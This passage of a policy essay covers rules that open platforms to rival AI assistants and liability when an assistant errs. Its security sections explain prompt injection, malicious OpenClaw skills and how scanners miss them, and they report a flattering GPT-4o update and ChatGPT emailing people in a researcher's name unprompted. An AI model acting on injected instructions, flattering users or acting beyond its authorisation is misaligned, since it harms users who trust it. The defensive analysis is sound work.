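OpenClaw can already connect to many services over the internet. The decision adds access to apps on the phone itself, including apps that have no connection for outside programs. A user could start a rival assistant by voice and ask it to move Thursday's meeting, and the assistant could then work in Gmail and Google Calendar through the same channel as Gemini. Users will have to consent to each kind of access.

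Google has until 1 August 2027 to meet most of these requirements, and until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for different wake words at the same time. When Google adds a function to any of the 11 features for its own services, it must offer that function to competitors simultaneously. It may not withhold access from an outside assistant because the user hasn't made it their default.

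The order's effect could depend on the certification rules. Google may limit five features to services that meet standards for privacy, security and system integrity, and either Google or independent certifiers will assess the applicants. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, start taking applications on 1 May and decide each one within four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, criticises this arrangement because the five restricted features include most of what an assistant needs to understand a situation and act on it. Google would define the tests, approve the outside certifiers and appoint the body that hears appeals. Some of the conditions are hard to measure, such as the requirements that an assistant have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google could also suspend a certified competitor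 if it had consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

The commentary contrasts this with an earlier decision, in which the Commission told Apple that a gatekeeper could not choose which outsiders benefit from access. It suggests that the Commission probably regards AI agents as riskier than the headphones and watches that connect to an iPhone. If so, the Commission has accepted some of the companies' security concerns, but in doing so has let Google help vet its own rivals.

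Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, reports that under the order, Google's own services must meet the same conditions, and users can exempt a particular service from certification on their own device. Bologa also writes that Google has appealed the Android decision, but the news story he cites appears to concern a separate order, issued the same day, about sharing search data.

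### WhatsApp and Amazon

The WhatsApp dispute began in October 2025, when Meta changed its terms for business customers. The new terms stopped AI companies from offering their assistants through the app, leaving only Meta's own chatbot. Meta later proposed to let competitors back in for a fee, which Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, called "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

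On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while it investigates. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that Meta had five working days to comply and that the Commission had not used such an emergency measure since 2019. The Commission published its full decision in October, rejecting Meta's arguments that competitors did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified shutting them out (summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

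Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a product for free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The complaint has some force, because carrying messages costs money and OpenAI can afford a reasonable fee. But it justifies charging these companies a fair price rather than excluding them. When the Commission ordered Google to share search data in July, it chose a price formula over free access.

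A US court ruling has helped outside agents without ordering anyone to build a connection for them. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, which includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued, and a lower court temporarily banned the agent from the site. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent.

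Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

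The ruling concerned a temporary ban. The judges assessed Amazon's chances under hacking law and did not decide the whole case, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to make its pages easy for agents to read, and retailers can still try to detect and obstruct agents by technical means.

### Should there be more rules?

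Supporters of access rules argue that ordinary competition law is too slow. Bruegel (2026), a research institute in Brussels, notes that a case can take a decade to produce a remedy, which is why the DMA sets duties in advance. The WhatsApp order supports this argument. Even with emergency powers, the Commission took about eight months to restore access, and a small company that reaches all its users through WhatsApp could fail in that time.

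Moure and colleagues would extend such duties to every large platform and to the AI companies that hold users' memories. They argue that MCP alone can't open a service to outside tools, because each service decides what to expose. Reddit and Twitter restricted or began charging for connections that outside developers had relied on. Moure and colleagues therefore want approved developers to have a right to read a user's data, with the user's consent, and a right to act for the user, such as by sending an email. The right to read would include any conclusions an assistant has drawn about its user that materially affect how it treats that person.

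Moure and colleagues take banking as their model. European law requires banks to give licensed companies free access to a customer's account data and payment functions if the customer agrees. In the United States, banks and financial technology companies developed a voluntary standard for sharing data, which now covers 114 million customer connections. Bankers such as Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan have complained about security risks and the strain on their systems. Moure and colleagues reply that licensing, limits on the number of requests and clear liability can deal with both problems. The precedent is encouraging, but as they acknowledge, bank records are far more uniform than an assistant's memories.

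Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) address access to base models in *AI Neutrality*, published through the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. They draft a law to establish a neutrality rule like the one Ramzanali and Wheeler propose. Under this law, model companies could still offer different tiers of service and refuse customers who break the law or misuse their models, but they could not unreasonably favour their own products. They note that English courts have imposed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century.

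Their main evidence is what happened to Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025, news reports said OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to several Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing product, Claude Code. Some frustrated customers left Windsurf, and OpenAI's purchase never went through.

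The case shows that a model company can hurt a business that depends on it, but it is weaker evidence that model companies can generally choose which applications succeed. Anthropic's action was temporary, according to Moure and colleagues, and Windsurf now offers more than 20 models from several companies. Kaplan's reason also deserves an answer, since few suppliers in any industry willingly help their main competitor. A neutrality law would require them to, which makes sense if customers have no other supplier but much less sense if they can switch models within a day.

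*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), recommends restraint in regulating AI. The DMA reflects the problems of older platforms such as search engines and app stores, where each new user makes the service more valuable to others. ICLE argues that this effect is much weaker for AI models. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have risen so quickly if incumbents could simply transfer their dominance to AI. In its view, regulators who impose detailed duties now may misjudge which companies have power and discourage experiments with new products.

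ICLE's evidence is stronger for chatbots than for agents. OpenAI didn't need Google's permission to make ChatGPT popular, but an assistant that acts in other apps on an Android phone needs access that Google controls. ICLE accepts that existing DMA duties can deal with this kind of problem and does not object to the Android proceeding itself. It warns about extending the duties to newer AI companies. The Commission has so far been cautious about that too, and considers the DMA adequate without amendment.

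The platforms' objections are mostly about safety. Google says opening Android could undermine privacy and security, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*. Before the July decision, *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a compromise in which everyone would get ordinary app access but only products with security certification would get deep access to the system. The Commission's final order resembles this compromise more than its critics might have expected, but it requires no certificate for some features, including the live microphone and camera.

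### Whose tools get in

Ribera said the Android decision would help smaller competitors. Small companies and people who run their own tools could both benefit, but this depends on how the rules define who gets access.

Certification favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that testing and paperwork cost an assistant's maker $100,000. A company with 10 million users would pay one cent per user, while a startup with 5,000 users would pay $20 per user. Someone who has assembled an assistant for one person would have to pay the full $100,000. OpenClaw's foundation could apply on behalf of its users, but a change of model might require a new certificate, as with the credentials that Kapoor and colleagues want.

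The option to exempt a service from certification may therefore matter more to such users than the certificate itself. The Commission forbids "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" and extra friction for outside services, so Google should not be able to hide the option deep in menus. But Google says scammers could talk people into using it, so the company has a reason to surround it with warnings. The terms Google publishes in 2027 will show how usable the option is.

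The six features that need no certificate offer a clearer gain. An open-weight model running on a phone will be able to use the hardware on the same terms as Google's models, and other apps will be able to share it. This makes it easier to replace the base model on the phone, as supporters of user-composed tools want, but only with models small enough to run there.

The WhatsApp order is less useful to individuals because it restores a connection for businesses. Someone who links OpenClaw to a personal WhatsApp account gets no obvious right from it. OpenAI is probably among the largest beneficiaries, as Meta complains, but smaller companies benefit too. Europe Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* mentions the makers of two little-known assistants, Poke and Agentik. They may need WhatsApp more than OpenAI does, because they have no billion-user app of their own.

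Of the three legal interventions, the Amazon ruling offers the most to people who assemble their own tools. If the user is the visitor to the shop, it should not matter whether the agent comes from Perplexity or from a folder on the user's computer, and nobody has to apply for a licence. The proposal by Moure and colleagues gives access to "accredited developers", which would exclude a person who writes a connector at home unless the law made an exception for private use. The neutrality law would help anyone who buys model access by the token, though courts would have to settle how it applies to flat-rate plans.

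People who never combine tools themselves can still benefit when large companies get access to one another's platforms. They can choose between integrated assistants, using ChatGPT instead of Gemini on an Android phone without losing many functions, and Google has to work harder to keep them. But this access does not make it any easier to leave ChatGPT later. As ICLE reads the DMA, a standalone AI product does not make a company like OpenAI a gatekeeper unless the product fits one of the law's existing categories. From 2027, OpenAI could therefore have a legal right to connect its assistant to a user's Android calendar, but no duty under the same law to let that user move what the assistant learns there to a competitor.

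## Who is responsible when something goes wrong

An assistant with access to a user's calendar and mailbox can send the wrong message. One company secures an entire integrated assistant, whereas FitzGerald accepts that people who use modular designs must take more responsibility for security themselves. Tools that someone combined at home may fail because nobody has tried that combination before, while a fault in Muse or Tasks in Gemini can affect every user on the same day.

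### Private data, strangers' text and the power to act

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it does not always tell them apart. Someone can hide an instruction in an email or a web page, and the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody has found a complete defence.

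The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on what data the agent holds and what actions it can take. An agent that reads strangers' text but holds no private data has nothing to leak. If an agent also reads private mail but cannot send or change anything, a hidden instruction may disrupt its work but cannot make it leak or alter the mail. An agent that has private data, reads strangers' text and can send or change things may send the data to a stranger or do something harmful in the user's name. The programmer Simon Willison called a version of this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

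Any assistant that answers mail, including Tasks in Gemini, has all three. But people who combine tools can create the same danger without noticing, because each part looks harmless. MK (2026), in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru who uses OpenClaw to track his groceries, summarise his Gmail, and switch on his PC and vacuum cleaner. This set-up reads text from strangers in his mailbox and can also start a computer in his home.

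Checking each tool separately can miss dangers that arise when tools are combined. Suppose an agent has five tools that read private data, six that read strangers' text and four that send or change something. There are only 15 tools to inspect, but taking one from each group gives 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 potentially dangerous combinations. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that scanners for OpenClaw's skills check individual skills but not the agent that uses them. One of the most downloaded skills lets an agent find and add other skills on its own, so the combination can change without the user choosing it.

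### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's library

ClawHub is the public library where people share skills for OpenClaw. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills there with help from an OpenClaw agent and checked every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, about 12 per cent of the library, and traced 335 to what appeared to be one campaign. Most posed as useful tools and told users to install another program first, which stole passwords and other data. Seventeen pretended to connect OpenClaw to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services, so someone who only wanted help with meetings could have installed one.

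By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a library of more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to about 8 per cent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites another security team's count of at least 1,184 by 5 February, which that team traced to twelve accounts. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The two teams probably counted differently, and neither counted victims. Koi sells protection against such add-ons, but it published the names of the 341 skills, which let others check its work.

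TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had switched to copying existing skills and adding malicious code to the copies later. One family of copies had 1.7 million downloads, though this may exaggerate its reach, since attackers in the earlier campaign had inflated their download counts. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a newer count by the security company Acronis.

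### Scanners and NemoClaw

Since February, OpenClaw has sent every skill on ClawHub to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google, where a Gemini model examines the skill's instructions and code. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. Skills are rechecked daily to help catch any that turn malicious later. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can mislead an agent in ordinary language without containing any malware.

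Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, tested how well such checks work. By June the library had 65,175 skills, and 78 per cent had neither a star nor a comment, so there was little sign that other users had examined them. Three scanners disagreed about 38 per cent of the skills they all covered. Two human reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. An AI-based scanner caught about 61 per cent of the skills the reviewers flagged, VirusTotal caught 25 per cent, and a program that analyses code caught 22 per cent.

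The sample came from only 276 skills with unchanged files. The reviewers flagged any concern that deserved a closer look, so the scanners may catch outright malware better than these figures suggest. But TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks found five malicious skills that had passed the checks. ClawHub removed the skills and banned the accounts.

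Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, a separate program that controls which files the agent can open, which connections it can make and which models receive its data. OpenShell blocks everything the user has not allowed, so NemoClaw does not depend on recognising every bad skill. According to Nvidia, even an agent that an attacker has taken over cannot override these limits, because OpenShell enforces them from outside the agent. The agent can propose a change to the limits, but the user has to approve it.

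This can stop an agent from sending a calendar to an unknown website, but it cannot make an errand safe if the errand requires private data, strangers' text and the power to act. For example, to move a meeting, the agent must read mail and send replies, and OpenShell cannot recognise a wrong reply sent through a permitted mail service. NemoClaw and OpenShell were still in early preview at the end of May. By December, Nvidia listed IBM, Perplexity and the maker of Hermes Agent among OpenShell's adopters, but adoption does not show how many attacks it stops.

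### When every user gets the same fault

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people excessively, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said that its pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It had no specific test for flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release and finished about a day later.

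None of these users had installed anything or changed a setting. Developers who paid for access to a fixed version of GPT-4o kept the old behaviour, as a careful user of separate tools could have done. But OpenAI could repair the fault for everyone within days, while someone who never updates their own set-up may keep a fault for years.

A company can also change its terms for everyone at once, as Google did when it restricted the accounts of OpenClaw users. If people keep their mail, photos, documents and assistant with one company, a single break-in could expose all of it, and a mistaken suspension could lock them out. FitzGerald suggests rotating between models so that no company accumulates the whole record. Each breach would then expose less, but a breach somewhere would be more likely. If four companies each have a 2 per cent chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one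 leaks its part is about 8 per cent, compared with a 2 per cent chance that a single company leaks everything. OpenClaw also concentrates some risk, because one home computer holds the memory files and the access to every connected account.

Sharing a system can do harm even if it never breaks down. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), with a mathematical model of companies that hire from the same applicants. In a simplified version, two companies compete for one outstanding applicant, and chance decides which chooses first. Each company's recruiters overlook such an applicant 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other's, so both companies overlook the applicant 4 per cent of the time. A screening program overlooks such an applicant only 10 per cent of the time, but if both companies use it, they overlook the same people,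 so both miss the applicant 10 per cent of the time.

If both companies rely on recruiters, one of them hires the applicant 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2²), so each has a 48 per cent chance of hiring them. A company that switches to the program raises its own chance to 54 per cent and cuts its rival's to 44 per cent. The rival can then raise its chance to 45 per cent by switching too. With both using the more accurate tool, the applicant gets a job only 90 per cent of the time, and each company is worse off than when both used recruiters.

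Assistants that make the same choices can harm their users if those users are competing. People whose assistants all apply for the same flat might suffer, but two people moving unrelated meetings would not. User-composed tools avoid this problem only if people choose different models, and they can still share other weak points. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a large redesign of OpenClaw that broke many existing skills at once.

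### A message to the wrong Anna

Suppose an OpenClaw user has a colleague and a client who are both called Anna. The user asks OpenClaw to tell Anna that Thursday's meeting is off. OpenClaw sends the message to the client, who cancels a $20,000 order and buys from a competitor. The user wants to recover the money, but everyone involved has a partial defence.

| Party | Best defence | Position under the new EU liability rules |
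|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The draft was reasonable for the contact details the model received | Liable as a manufacturer if its software is defective |
| Connector author | The connector returned both Annas, as its documentation describes | Exempt if the connector is free, open-source and non-commercial |
| Harness project | The user had switched off approval before sending | Probably exempt, since a non-profit foundation gives OpenClaw away |
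| User | The agent had handled a hundred earlier messages correctly | Not a manufacturer |

A user of Tasks in Gemini would have one company to complain to. Google chose the model, the harness and the mail connection, so it could not blame another supplier for how they worked together. But Tasks asks before it sends an email, so Google could reply that the user approved the address, and the user might not be compensated.

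The most relevant recent law is the EU's new product liability directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including cloud-based AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Makers of defective components are liable too. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which matters when only the company that owns the assistant has the records. Product Law Perspective (2026) adds that companies cannot use contracts to exclude or limit this liability to injured people.

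The directive would not help this user, because it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not lost business. The user would have a better claim if the assistant had destroyed their family photos. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand.

The rules also fit a finished product better than a combination users assemble themselves. heise's *Software providers beware* explains that a connected service counts as a component if someone integrated it under the manufacturer's control. An OpenClaw user who picks a model and a connector does the integrating, so there may be no manufacturer to hold liable for a fault that arises only from the combination. According to the European Parliament's summary, though, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with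 the one in question. A connector that fails with every popular model could therefore be defective even if it follows the standard.

Giving an assistant away does not necessarily exempt a company from liability. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity. Protection may also arrive late in some countries, because a directive alone does not let someone sue a private company, and each country must first pass its own law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline for doing so, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

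A user who loses money has to rely on contracts and ordinary negligence claims. OpenClaw's licence provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability. In 2025, OpenAI's American consumer terms limited its liability to $100 or the user's payments over the previous year, whichever was greater. Under those terms, someone on a $20 monthly plan could have recovered at most $240 of the $20,000, though consumer law can override such limits. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses their AI agents cause.

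The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove claims based on a company's carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are now split over bringing such rules back.

### Is openness unsafe?

Google's security objection to opening Android also serves its commercial interest, which is a reason to check the objection but does not make it false. Bologa wrote in December 2026 that when regulators examine such an objection, they must be able to uphold it as well as reject it. An inquiry is useless if it always favours access or always believes the platform.

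The malicious skills support a narrow version of the companies' claim, that a library where almost anyone can publish software that gains access to private data is dangerous without strong checks. The skills are weak evidence against letting an established company's assistant use an Android calendar, since regulators know who runs it and can punish misconduct. Integrated assistants also make mistakes. Bologa cites a researcher's account in Nature of giving ChatGPT no instruction beyond "continue", after which it emailed people in the researcher's name without clear authorisation.

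Bologa proposes testing assistants with a malicious meeting invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn. Google's own assistant, Gemini, would face the same tests. If Gemini failed 3 per cent of them and a rival failed 20 per cent, Google would have a good reason to withhold access until the rival improved. If the rival also failed 3 per cent, excluding it would not protect users from these attacks. Small differences are harder to establish, because reliably distinguishing a 3 per cent failure rate from 5 per cent takes about 1,500 trials of each assistant.

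Even a real danger does not justify excluding a rival if a smaller restriction would deal with it. The Digital Markets Act allows only security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. If the main danger is that the assistant will send an unwanted email, for instance, Google could require the user to approve every message first. Kaoutar El Maghraoui of IBM thinks integration matters for security in some domains and much less in others. An assistant that tracks groceries on a separate device needs less protection than one that handles patients' records.

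### Limits, certificates and managed bundles

Limited permissions require the least new organisation, because users can set many of them without anyone's consent. A user could let the agent read the calendar and draft replies, but send each message themselves. This would have saved the order if the user had noticed the wrong Anna's address. People who approve fifty messages a day soon stop reading them, so a better rule might require approval only for messages going outside the user's company. Someone still has to maintain the software that enforces the rule, but they do not have to see the user's mail or approve each change to the set-up.

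Certifying parts requires an organisation that can test them, identify their publishers and withdraw a certificate when something changes. Nvidia now verifies some skills itself. But a certificate can create false confidence. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that another library still offered a malicious skill, listed with three security audits marked "pass". Even an accurate certificate for one skill does not cover using it with other tools.

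A managed bundle goes furthest in making an organisation responsible again, because one supplier chooses the parts, tests them together and keeps them up to date. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, reports that OpenShell is coming to agents from Perplexity and ServiceNow, whose customers will not have to assemble the protection themselves. In the EU, a company that sells such a bundle under its own brand can be liable for a defective free component inside it, even though the volunteers who wrote that component are exempt.

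The supplier of a bundle does not have to forbid replacements. It could promise in its contract to cover losses up to a stated amount when a combination it has tested fails. A customer could still install an untested model, but would bear the risk of that change.
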